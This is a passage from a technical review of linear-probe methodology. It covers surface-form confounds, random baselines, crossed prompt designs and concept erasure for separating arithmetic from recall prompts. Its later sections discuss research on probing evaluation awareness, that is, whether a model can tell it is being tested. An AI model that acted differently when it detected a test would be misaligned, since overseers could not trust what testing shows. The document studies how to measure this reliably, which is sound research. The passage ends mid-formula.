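A control task would miss surface confounds. Its labels are random, so they don't depend on whether a prompt contains digits, but the real labels are correlated with digits. A probe that only detects digits would therefore do very well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, giving it excellent selectivity (the difference between the two accuracies). Control tasks are designed to catch probes that memorise many arbitrary associations, but a probe can usually exploit a surface confound by learning one simple rule.

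Later work also disputes what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a look-up table that stores the label of each known word and guesses the most common label for the rest. Such a task seems far removed from the ones researchers care about. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The score therefore depends both on the probe and on how easily it can identify words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang say that control tasks complement random baselines rather than replace them.

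### Token embeddings and random weights

A probe on the token embeddings, before any layer has run, measures what can be predicted from the identity of the tokens. If it reads only the last token, it can detect only that token. In *MIRAGE* (2026), an experiment on 40 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, such a probe had an AUROC of 1.000, which fell to 0.500 when the prompts all ended in the same token. Probes on later layers still separated the prompts. Nabi's prompts share a template, so an embedding probe at the last token would give no information about their digits or vocabulary.

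Averaging the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens gives a much better baseline. Like TF-IDF, it ignores word order, but it also uses similarities between embeddings. Digits have related embeddings, so the probe can recognise numbers that weren't in its training data. Averaging preserves the share of digits in the prompt but loses most of the information about length, which the researcher can add as an extra feature.

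Embeddings can contain specific information, such as roughly where a place is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports results from linear probes trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and probes on the trained layers did only slightly better. Without the embedding baseline, a researcher might have attributed the whole result to the layers.

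The paper takes its title from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The equivalent experiment for language models is to run the full analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. This copy can't calculate or recall anything, but it gives every token its own vector and its attention modules mix these vectors into later positions, so a probe may be able to tell which words the prompt contained.

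The comparison also yields a significance test. The researcher creates $B$ random copies, repeats the analysis on each, and counts how many score at least as well as the trained model:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that match or beat it}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than those on the copies.

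The gap is sometimes larger. *SAEBench* (2025) reports a probing accuracy of 94 per cent for a trained model and 84 per cent for one with random weights. Training adds ten points, but most of the accuracy above chance is there without it. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to label, have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that a common score for the quality of those labels was similar for trained and random models.

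A variant keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, so it tests what the trained layers add to the meanings of individual words. In the experiment with place names, the random layers lowered the explained variation from 45 to about 38 per cent. The final layers of the trained model explained clearly more than 38 per cent.

Nabi ran neither baseline. I expect a randomly initialized copy of Qwen3-0.6B to separate the 400 prompts well above chance because their vocabulary is so distinctive, but this needs testing. Even if the trained model separated them better, that would not show that it calculates. Training also teaches a model that "integer" and "parallelogram" belong to the same subject, and that alone would help it separate mathematics from trivia.

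### Prompts with misleading wording

Nabi's paper is a single-author preprint about one small model, and it seems not to have been replicated. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test and covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of its probes predicts whether a request needs only a look-up or also some processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison. Half of the probe's 1,600 training requests come mainly from benchmarks, including TriviaQA for look-ups and GSM8K for processing, so they have the usual surface-form confound. The other half is better controlled, because each everyday scenario includes requests of both kinds.

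In Llama 3.1 8B, this probe classified 97.28 per cent of 920 test requests correctly. It did best at layer 7 of 32, but had already reached 92.5 per cent on validation requests at layer 1. Choo and colleagues then tested it on 70 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One states that a report lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. It contains a number and the words "how many" but requires no calculation.

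| Method | Correct out of 70 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, words and word pairs | 31 | 44.29 |
| TF-IDF with character sequences | 31 | 44.29 |
| E5, a neural text encoder | 39 | 55.71 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 67.14 |

The probe does better than the word counts here, so it doesn't rely only on the information they contain. But it gets a third of the requests wrong, compared with fewer than 3 per cent in the main test, which suggests that much of its usual accuracy depends on typical wording. It gets only eight more requests right than E5 does. A correct answer from the probe shows at most that the activations represent what the request calls for. The model could represent that before doing any of the work, or without being able to do it.

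The position of the measurement may also matter. *Why2Speak* studied how models decide whether to intervene. Probes did only slightly better than TF-IDF on the prompt before the model reasoned in writing, but much better afterwards. This fits with the idea that some information appears only once the model works through a problem. But a fair baseline for the later measurement would also have to include the written reasoning, which may contain an explicit decision.

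### When training rotates the direction

Nabi also tested whether the direction stays the same after reinforcement learning, as DiRL assumes. Nabi compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further on GSM8K. Across the layers, the old and new mean-difference directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. In the final layer, even the two models' activations for the same prompt had an average similarity of only 0.489. Xia and colleagues measured a rotation of less than 6 degrees in their own training, which penalised drift from the original model. Both results can be right, but Nabi's shows that the direction isn't stable under every kind of training.

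After training, a new probe still separated the prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. Nabi infers that the model kept the information but changed how it represents it. However, the prompts' vocabulary may explain the unchanged score. The prompts were the same 400 as before, and the text-only baselines could categorise 96 per cent of them from their vocabulary alone, so any model that represents the words in its prompt could have passed this test.

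## Designing matched arithmetic and factual prompts

A text-only baseline can expose a surface confound, but removing it requires different prompts. Arithmetic and factual prompts can be made to look more alike, but not identical. A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the tokens it receives, so two prompts that call for different processing must differ somewhere in their text.

Any such difference also changes the activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same final activation at the last token. Their proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for every parameter setting or for only a vanishingly small share of them. They rule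 out the first case by showing how to construct a setting where the distance is not zero. A randomly initialised model therefore has zero probability of giving both prompts the same activation, and they prove that gradient descent preserves this property. They also found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six trained models.

The theorem guarantees only that the distance is above zero, so a linear probe may still be unable to use it. Matching doesn't require identical prompts anyway. It requires that surface features don't predict the label across the whole set. If half of the calculation prompts and half of the recall prompts contain digits, then

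$$P(\text{calculation} \mid \text{digits}) = P(\text{calculation}) = 0.5$$

and a probe gains nothing by detecting digits.

Balancing each feature separately can still leave a confound. Suppose the calculation prompts are either short with digits or long without them, and the recall prompts are either long with digits or short without them. Neither digits nor length alone predicts the label, but together they identify it for every prompt. Balancing the combinations of features too is safer.

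### Crossing the task with the format

The simplest balanced set crosses the task with the way numbers are written:

| | Digits | Number words |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 17 + 25 = | seventeen plus twenty-five equals |
| Recall | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in the year | Apollo eleven landed on the Moon in the year |

Each cell stands for many prompts of the same kind. Half of the prompts in each task now contain digits, and the answer to all four prompts is a number.

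The arithmetic and factual prompts still differ in many ways. Arithmetic prompts end in "=" or "equals" and factual prompts end in "year", so a probe can separate the tasks at layer 0. The arithmetic prompts are also shorter, and only the factual prompts are about spaceflight. Arithmetic answers have two digits and factual answers have four, and the model may write either in digits or in words.

Changing the format also alters the sums more than the factual prompts, because it replaces the sums' operators as well as their digits. Even spelling out the numbers alone replaces two of the five Llama 3 tokens in "17 + 25 =", compared with one of the ten in the Apollo prompt (if each word is one token).

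### Working out the effects

Suppose a researcher projects the activations onto some direction and gets these average scores, which are invented:

| | Digits | Number words |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 9 | 3 |
| Recall | 7 | 1 |

The usual experiment compares sums written in digits with facts that contain no digits, so it uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The gap between those cells is 8, which looks like a large difference between calculation and recall.

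The other two cells show where the gap comes from. Write $y_{CD}$ for the average score of calculation prompts with digits, $y_{RW}$ for recall prompts with number words, and so on. The task effect is the difference between calculation and recall, averaged over the two formats:

$$T = \frac{(y_{CD} - y_{RD}) + (y_{CW} - y_{RW})}{2} = \frac{(9-7)+(3-1)}{2} = 2$$

The digit effect is the difference between digits and words, averaged over the two tasks:

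$$F = \frac{(y_{CD} - y_{CW}) + (y_{RD} - y_{RW})}{2} = \frac{(9-3)+(7-1)}{2} = 6$$

So digits account for 6 of the 8 units and the task for 2. Adding the two formulas gives $T + F = y_{CD} - y_{RW}$, so the usual comparison always measures the sum of the two effects. Comparing spelled-out sums with facts in digits measures $T - F$, which is 3 − 7 = −4. A researcher who compared only those two cells would conclude that the direction points towards recall.

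The interaction measures whether the digit effect is the same for both tasks:

$$I = (y_{CD} - y_{CW}) - (y_{RD} - y_{RW}) = (9-3)-(7-1) = 0$$

If sums in digits had scored 13 instead of 9, the task effect would be 6 units in digits and 2 in words, an interaction of 4. The average task effect would also be 4, which would not match the effect in either format.

A non-zero interaction might mean that the model calculates when given digits but does something else when given number words. The simple attention head described earlier could also produce an interaction, because its score depends on the share of digit tokens, and spelling out the numbers would lower the score of the sum by more than that of the fact. Spelling out the operators could have a similar effect, because they change only in the calculation row. Before treating an interaction as evidence about processing, I would equalise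 the number of digits in the two rows, perhaps by using facts that mention two numbers, such as "In 1969, the number of astronauts aboard Apollo 11 was".

Interactions are also harder to measure. If each cell has $n$ independent prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for each main effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. With $\sigma = 4$ and 100 prompts per cell, the standard errors are 0.4 and 0.8. Prompts that share a template aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

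Applying the same formulas to the four average activation vectors, instead of the four average scores, gives a task direction, a digit direction and an interaction vector. The usual mean-difference direction is the sum of the first two. The researcher should estimate these directions on one group of prompts and measure the scores on another, since a direction fitted to a few hundred prompts will exaggerate the gap between those prompts.

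### Adding controls

In the Apollo example, the task effect of 2 could still come from the endings, the length, the subject or the size of the answer. Each control below addresses some of these.

| Control | Example | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts with numeric answers | "The number of US states is", paired with "23 + 27 =" | The answer | Subject, numbers in the prompt |
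| Copying a number | "A box holds 17 books and 25 cups. The number of cups in the box is" | Numbers in the prompt, type of answer | The answer is already in the prompt |
| One expression, two instructions | Calculate 2 * 1 + 3, or spell it out | Digits and operators | Wording of the instruction, type of answer, difficulty |
| Equal token counts | Every prompt has 12 tokens | Length, for one tokenizer | Share and position of digits |
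| Identical endings | Every prompt ends in "Answer:" | Last token | Everything before the ending, expected answer |
| Matched accuracy | Only items that the model gets right in every version | Failed attempts | How the model reached the right answer |

Pairing each numeric fact with a sum that has the same answer, as in the earlier example about iron, matches the size of the answer as well as its type. It does little to reduce the differences in digits and operators that a probe can detect in the early layers.

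**Copying.** A copying prompt contains numbers and has a numeric answer, but requires neither a calculation nor a stored fact. If its score is close to that of the sums, the direction is probably tracking numbers. The same opening sentence can serve all three tasks. After "A box holds 17 books and 25 cups", the prompt can continue in any of these ways:

- "The number of items in the box is" (calculation, 42)
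- "The number of cups in the box is" (copying, 25)
- "The number of states in the US is" (recall, 50)

The digits and the last token are identical, each continuation has eight words, and the calculation and copying prompts differ by a single word.

If every calculation prompt used "items", that word would become a confound. Making the task depend on a relation between words can avoid this. "A box holds 17 red cups and 25 blue cups. The number of cups in the box is" requires addition. Changing the first "cups" to "books" turns it into a copying task. If "cups" and "books" swap roles in half of the prompts, neither noun predicts the task. A linear classifier on the raw word counts then has an AUROC of 0.5, because the label depends on whether the two counted nouns match.

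Recall is harder to disguise because the prompt has to name what the fact is about. The researcher can at least use the same names in calculation prompts, as in "A map covers 17 states in the US and 25 states in Brazil. The number of states on the map is". An irrelevant opening sentence may also disturb recall, so the researcher should test recall with and without one.

**One expression under two instructions.** The closest existing design compares calculating an expression with rewriting it. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used 500 pairs of prompts for each of ten tasks, four of which form a crossed design:

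| | Expression in digits | Expression in words |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate | The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is (5) | The answer to two times one plus three equals is (five) |
| Rewrite | The spelled-out form of 2 * 1 + 3 = is (two times one plus three) | The numerical formula for two times one plus three is (2 * 1 + 3) |

Each task has one version whose answer starts with a digit and another whose answer starts with a word. The averaged task effect is therefore free of simple effects of the input and output vocabulary. However, the answers to the top-left and bottom-right prompts are the ones that start with a digit, so an interaction could come entirely from whether the next token is a digit or a word.

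Rewriting an expression isn't factual recall, so the design isolates calculation but doesn't show how calculation resembles or differs from remembering. The model might also work out the sum when asked only to spell it out, particularly after an equals sign, and the comparison would then underestimate the effect of calculation. In another of the paper's tasks, the model has to give the first term to calculate in 6 + 2 * 5. The answer, 2 * 5, starts with a digit copied from the prompt, so this version controls for the type of answer but still requires the model to apply the order of operations. A later section covers the paper's results, which concern circuits.

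Researchers who write their own prompts can match token counts exactly without losing most of the data. Nabi had to work with existing questions, and near-exact pairing left only 20 of them. Researchers can remove length as a cue by making every prompt the same length, such as 12 tokens, or by giving both tasks the same distribution of lengths, such as from 8 to 20 tokens. The second option also lets them measure how length affects the score. Any padding should use the same words in both tasks.

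**Identical endings.** Ending every prompt with "Answer:" makes the last token the same. A longer shared ending also moves the sum's equals sign outside the range of attention heads that attend only to the last few tokens.

**Matched accuracy.** Writing sums in words instead of digits makes them harder for language models. In Kisako and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.0 per cent of the expressions correctly in digits and 85.2 per cent in words. Gemma 2 2B answered 66.6 per cent correctly in digits and 41.2 per cent in words. All five models scored at least 99.6 per cent on both rewriting tasks, so calculation and rewriting also differ in difficulty. A direction that separates the two might therefore partly reflect the model's uncertainty.

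Keeping only correct answers helps, but the researcher should keep an expression only if the model gets both the digit and word versions right. Filtering each cell separately would leave easier sums in the word version than in the digit version. If the two versions used the same 500 expressions, keeping only those answered correctly in both would leave between 406 and 426 for Llama and between 39 and 206 for Gemma, depending on how far the mistakes overlap. The number left for Gemma may be too small for a probe.

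A correct answer still doesn't show that the model calculated. In people, single-digit sums and multiplication tables are often arithmetic facts, which *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* defines as problems whose solutions come straight from long-term memory. Models may also have memorised common sums. Larger operands reduce this risk but make it harder to match accuracy and length. Conversely, Nabi points out that a model may answer factual questions through reasoning as well as retrieval. The labels "arithmetic" and "factual" therefore describe what the researcher expects a prompt to require, and matching the prompts' surface form doesn't show how the model answered them.

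### Subject matter

Two prompts can match in digits, length, ending and answer even when one is about mathematics and the other is about history. Subject matter is a separate confound because it depends on what the words mean. A direction for mathematics could respond to words like "hypotenuse" and "remainder" in prompts that have no numbers and need no calculation.

Recalled mathematical facts are the natural test. The right angle in this second crossed design belongs to mathematics, but a model doesn't need to calculate anything to know how many degrees it has:

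| | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The sum of 38 and 52 is | A clinic with 38 nurses and 52 doctors has a staff of |
| Recall | The number of degrees in a right angle is | The atomic number of thorium is |

All four answers are 90. If the right-angle question scores close to the sum and far from the thorium question, the direction tracks subject matter. If it scores close to the thorium question, and the clinic prompt scores close to the sum, calculation is a better explanation. The recall prompts have no numbers in their wording, so the full design would also need versions of them that open with an irrelevant sentence like the one about the box.

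Amalric and Dehaene (2019), in *A distinct cortical network for mathematical knowledge in the human brain*, ran a similar test on people. They scanned the brains of 14 professional mathematicians as they judged spoken statements true or false. Some statements were identities that mathematicians know by heart, such as the expansion of (a + b)². Others applied these identities to particular expressions, such as (z − 1)² = z² − 2z + 1, or concerned trigonometry, complex numbers and geometry. The non-mathematical statements were factual claims about music, painting, literature and film.

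The same regions of the parietal and temporal lobes responded more strongly to every kind of mathematics than to the other facts. Average activity across these regions rose for all 60 mathematical statements and fell for all 12 non-mathematical ones. Neither the memorised identities nor their applications differed significantly from the rest of the mathematics. If the experiment had compared only applied algebra with facts about literature, the researchers could easily have taken these regions for a calculation network. The response to memorised identities suggests that the regions respond to mathematical content rather than to calculation.

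Difficulty doesn't explain the result well. Participants took an average of 0.88 seconds to judge the memorised identities, 1.11 for the non-mathematical facts and 1.44 for the statements about complex numbers. The identities were therefore easier than the non-mathematical facts and the complex-number statements harder, but both activated the same regions. When difficulty can't be matched exactly, a model experiment could include some sums that the model finds easier than the factual questions and some that it finds harder, then check whether both differ from the factual questions in the same way.

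The statements in Amalric and Dehaene's first experiment were similar in duration but differed in grammar, and they found that activity in language regions rose with grammatical complexity. Their second experiment used a 2 × 2 × 2 design that crossed mathematical content with the presence of a negation and of the word "some". Each mathematical statement had a non-mathematical partner with the same number of words and the same grammatical categories, along the lines of "The sine function is periodical" and "London buses are red". Accuracy and response times were also similar for the two kinds of content.

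Only mathematical content significantly affected the mathematical regions. However, the mathematical statements were less clearly separated from the others. Activity rose for 27 of the 48 mathematical statements and fell for 43 of the 48 others. Grammar may account for part of the original contrast, or the simpler statements may have engaged these regions less.

The main weakness of this comparison is the label "known by heart". Amalric and Dehaene suggest that experts manipulate mathematical concepts even when they judge a familiar identity. If so, the comparison didn't fully separate retrieval from calculation. Other studies do find a difference between the two within arithmetic. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which 28 adults reported how they had solved each problem. The angular gyrus was most active for problems they said they had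 retrieved, while a wider frontal and parietal network was active for those they said they had calculated. Labelling each problem by how the person solved it is better than guessing from its appearance, but there is no equally convenient way to do this for a language model. These experiments are a precedent for the design, but they don't show what a model's activations contain.

### Testing a probe on the other format

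A crossed set also allows a stricter test of a probe. The researcher trains the probe on one format, such as prompts with digits, and tests it on the other, such as prompts with number words. The training prompts for both tasks then contain digits, so the presence of digits can't help the probe learn the label.

Suppose the invented scores vary little within each cell. A researcher who trains on the usual pair of cells, with averages of 9 and 1, would put the threshold at 5 and classify every training prompt correctly. In the other two cells, spelled-out sums score 3 and facts with digits score 7, so the same threshold would misclassify every prompt. The direction sorts prompts by format, which the researcher could not have discovered from the original pair alone.

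The threshold can also make a good probe look useless. A probe trained on the digit column would set its threshold at 8, halfway between 9 and 7. Both cells in the word column score below 8, so it would classify all the word prompts as recall and get half of them right. But spelled-out sums still score higher than spelled-out facts, so the AUROC would be close to 1.0. For tests across formats, researchers should report AUROC or subtract each format's average score before applying the threshold.

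Both versions of an item should go in the training set or both in the test set. If "17 + 25 =" is in the training set and its spelled-out version is in the test set, the probe may classify the test version by its numbers. A probe can also succeed on a new format without detecting a calculation. Models probably represent "plus" partly like "+", just as they represent number words partly like digits, so a probe that detects an operator in either form would pass the test.

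Holding out whole templates also keeps the same sentence patterns from appearing in both the training and test sets, as they usually do when researchers assign prompts at random. When the sets share patterns, a probe can do well on new numbers just by learning that prompts of the form "The sum of … and … is" are calculations.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, show how a large crossed set of prompts can guard against surface-form confounds, though they study logic. They combined 2 vocabularies, 48 contents, 14 families of templates and 8 forms of argument to make 10,752 items, then removed 32 in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, leaving 10,720. They used 11 of the template families for fitting and kept the other 3 for testing. A further test replaced the ordinary vocabulary with pronounceable nonsense words. The rule's conclusion was either positive or negated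 and the argument either valid or invalid, and each of the four combinations had 2,680 items, so negation in the conclusion did not predict the correct answer.

Their response labels were another possible confound, because most of their tasks asked for a 1 or a 2. They therefore gave the models the same general-knowledge questions once with the labels 1 and 2 and once with A and B. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, so any larger difference after an intervention would point to an effect on the labels. Arithmetic experiments need this control even more, since "1" is both a label and a number.

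### Text-only baselines on the matched set

Matching can reduce one cue but leave another nearly intact, as when Nabi's length bins left most of the vocabulary cue in place. Researchers should therefore rerun every baseline on the final prompts, using the same split as the probe.

When the training and test prompts use different formats, averaged token embeddings are a better baseline than word counts, because a word-count classifier trained on "+" and "=" has no weights for "plus" and "equals". Combinations of features can also predict the label, so at least one baseline should be able to use them, for instance a small decision tree with digit counts and prompt length as inputs.

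### Removing surface features from the activations

Even after careful matching, prompts may differ in some feature that the researcher can measure but can't balance. One option is to remove it from the activations. *LEACE (2023)* gives a precise condition for success. No linear classifier can predict a feature better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. (This assumes a convex training loss, such as the one used in logistic regression.)

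To reach that condition, the method first transforms the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. It then removes the part that varies with the feature and reverses the whitening. In one formula,

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \bar{h})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, $W$ is the whitening matrix, $W^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse and $P$ projects onto the directions associated with the feature. For a yes-or-no feature such as the presence of digits, $P$ removes one direction. Among all linear methods that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least in terms of mean squared distance.

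In a balanced crossed design, removing the digit direction leaves the task effect largely unchanged. Suppose the digit effect of 6 and the task effect of 2 lie along perpendicular directions, with the same spread in every cell. Removing the digit direction then changes the four averages from 9, 3, 7 and 1 to 6, 6, 4 and 4. The two formats now have equal averages within each task, and the tasks still differ by 2.

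The usual comparison has only the cells that score 9 and 1, so the same method would move both averages to 5. Every calculation has digits and no recall prompt does, so equalizing the averages for prompts with and without digits also equalizes them for the two tasks. Sahoo and colleagues had this problem when they removed benchmark identity from activations, because their reasoning labels coincided with the benchmarks.

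Partial overlap is also a problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a feature and a task are associated, linearly removing the feature can't leave a linear task signal that is free of it. If the feature is the presence of digits, any linear score that still separates the tasks after removal must also differ between prompts with and without digits within at least one task.

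Suppose that 80 per cent of the prompts with digits are calculations, compared with 20 per cent of those without, and that calculations score $d$ higher than recall in both formats. If $m_D$ and $m_W$ are the average scores of recall prompts with and without digits, removing digits requires

$$m_D + 0.8d = m_W + 0.2d$$

so $m_D = m_W - 0.6d$. With $d = 2$, facts with digits now score 1.2 units lower than facts without them. Calculations with digits are only 0.8 units above recall prompts without digits, while calculations without digits are 3.2 units above recall prompts with them. The removal has reversed the digit confound within each task and shrunk the gap for the most common kind of pair. A low score after removal could therefore mean that the task signal came from digits, or that the method removed much of a real task signal along with them.

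He and colleagues propose removing the feature within each task instead, using a single transformation for all prompts. In their experiments on chest X-rays, this recovered most of the task performance that the standard method had lost. The approach would suit arithmetic prompts, since it isolates the effect of digits by comparing sums with sums and facts with facts. But it needs prompts with and without digits in both tasks, so it won't work on a dataset in which every sum has digits and no fact does.

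*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal (2025)* presents another method, which removes a feature while keeping the activations' covariance with the task label unchanged. This may help keep a classifier accurate, but it is less useful for deciding whether a task signal is real, because the method preserves the association with the label regardless of what produced it.

None of these methods guarantees success on new prompts. The averages are equal only in the data used to fit the transformation, and a linear probe trained on that data to predict the removed feature will have an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. He and colleagues find that the error on new data grows with $d/n$, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions and $n$ the number of examples used for fitting. With Qwen3-0.6B's 1,024 dimensions, this ratio is about 2.6 for 400 prompts and 0.1 for 10,000. Nonlinear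 traces of the feature can also remain, and if the researcher edits only one position, later layers can reintroduce the feature from other tokens. A check for remaining digit information therefore needs held-out prompts, both linear and nonlinear classifiers, and separate results for calculation and recall.

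## Probe tests that vary format and content independently

The most thorough tests of this kind so far concern evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers look for it with the same mean-difference directions and linear probes they use on arithmetic. Test prompts usually come from benchmarks and ordinary prompts from chat logs, so the two look different, as sums and trivia questions do.

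No equivalent test seems to exist for probes that distinguish calculation from recall. The closest study uses arithmetic and factual statements, but its probes detect whether a statement is true.

### True and false statements about sums and cities

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France". Half of the statements in each dataset were true, so the presence of digits or an equals sign couldn't predict the label. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained only on equations with one operation also separated true from false statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 of 32. Sums and facts therefore seem to share a truth signal despite their different surface forms.

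The probes reached almost perfect scores on simple city statements in the early to middle layers, but did well on equations only much later. The delay could be due to either the calculation or the digits. Counting statements help separate these explanations. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" needs only two look-ups, while the same sentence with five cities requires counting. Results for the two-city version resembled those for the simple city statements. With five cities, the truth signal appeared late, as it did for equations, and the best AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8.

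The five-city prompts are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of length. But most of the drop had already appeared with three cities. Length alone would probably have produced a steadier decline, so this is fairly good evidence that the difference comes from processing.

They also tested whether the template affected the directions. Directions from bare statements differed greatly from those from the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", and for simple facts the two were nearly at right angles. Changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference, but removing "Answer" made the directions close to those from bare statements again. A nonsense opening ("Green table running bright.") with the same ending also changed the directions, though by less. So the ending seems to account for much of the shift, and adding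 "Answer:" to match the last tokens of two prompt sets may change the direction the experiment measures.

Quirke comes closer to comparing tasks, using linear read-outs from selected attention heads to identify a prompt's task family, such as arithmetic or dates, with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. Control prompts that shared an answer or a format but differed in task showed that the main directions in those heads sometimes followed surface form. Each family had only 25 prompts with fixed templates, so it is not known whether the read-outs would still work on reworded prompts.

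### Everyday requests in benchmark layout

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct could tell evaluation prompts from real-world ones. Their probes also classified existing safety tests as evaluations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked whether such probes merely recognise what benchmarks look like, using a crossed design:

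| | Test | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form text | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue dataset | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and matched each bin with an equal number of chat messages, which gave 1,076 prompts per set. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, did the rewriting.

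The first probe was trained on last-token activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using only the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat messages. A second probe was trained on all four sets so that layout no longer predicted the label, which Devbunova calls paired training. The table gives the percentage of prompts each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

| Training | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Chat messages | Rewritten chat messages |
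|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe looks nearly perfect on the two sets it was trained on, yet it labelled 94.5 per cent of the rewritten everyday requests as tests. Under the formulas for a crossed design, layout accounts for 96.7 of the probe's 98.8 percentage points and the purpose of the prompt for 2.2. After paired training, purpose accounts for 95.7 points and layout for 2.9. These figures count only scores above a threshold, so they exaggerate the contrast somewhat. For example, the usual probe may have scored MuTual lines a little higher than chat messages, even though it labelled none of either as tests.

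A formal style didn't have the same effect as benchmark layout. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in an academic tone but left them as free text, the usual probe labelled almost none of them as tests. The probe was evidently responding to features like answer options and fixed templates. The results were similar at every reported layer from 8 to 31.

The rewriting introduced a confound. Some rewritten prompts contained a filled-in answer, and the probe labelled only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests until Devbunova removed these answers. Anyone who uses a language model to rewrite sums or factual questions should check for the same problem, particularly if the rewritten sums include their results.

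### What the repaired probe may have learned

Paired training clearly stopped the probe from relying on layout, but the probe may not be detecting whether a prompt is a test. All the everyday prompts, including the rewritten ones, came from ShareGPT, and none of the tests did. A probe that detected the subjects people discuss with chatbots would do well on both layouts.

The MuTual result makes this explanation plausible. The probe labelled 100 per cent of the MuTual lines as tests, although the opening line of a dialogue hardly indicates that someone is testing the model, and Devbunova describes the set as a proxy. The held-out prompts came from the same four sets as the training prompts, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the probe had learned to recognise the sources. Sources are often easy to recognise even when the format is the same. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only their two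 benchmarks with four answer options, a probe still distinguished them almost perfectly. A stricter test would train the probe on some sources and evaluate it on tests and everyday requests from others.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused the four prompt sets but used the models' own classifications instead of probes. The best model had an AUROC of 0.622, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491. It classified prompts by layout, correctly labelling more than 90 per cent of the benchmark questions as tests but almost none of the rewritten messages as everyday requests.

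So a probe on this model's activations can separate the sets almost perfectly while the model's own answers are no better than chance. The model may represent a prompt's purpose without using that information when asked about it, or the probe may be detecting the prompt's source. Nayan and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because their own probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' answers below chance. But rewriting can preserve subject matter and other traces of the source, so this result doesn't rule out the second explanation.

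Another way to reduce dependence on format is to choose parts of the model that respond to it less. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) varied concept and question format separately in Llama 3.1 70B. It compared the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the answer to the heads whose activations were most similar for the same concept. In the first group, vectors from prompts with the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 and clustered by format instead of concept. In the second group, the average was 0.55, and the vectors clustered by concept but still carried some information about format.

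### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Rewriting prompts into a second format shows whether a probe depends on the first format, but not how much the result depends on exact wording, because each format still has only one version. Noël's experiment, described earlier, varies the wording by placing identical task text in six evaluation framings and six deployment framings. Directions from the same pair of framings had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs averaged 0.3749.

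Let $e_i$ be the average activation under evaluation framing $i$ and $p_j$ the average under deployment framing $j$. Each average consists of a part common to its side and a part specific to the wording, so

$$d_{ij} = e_i - p_j = (\bar e - \bar p) + (e_i - \bar e) - (p_j - \bar p)$$

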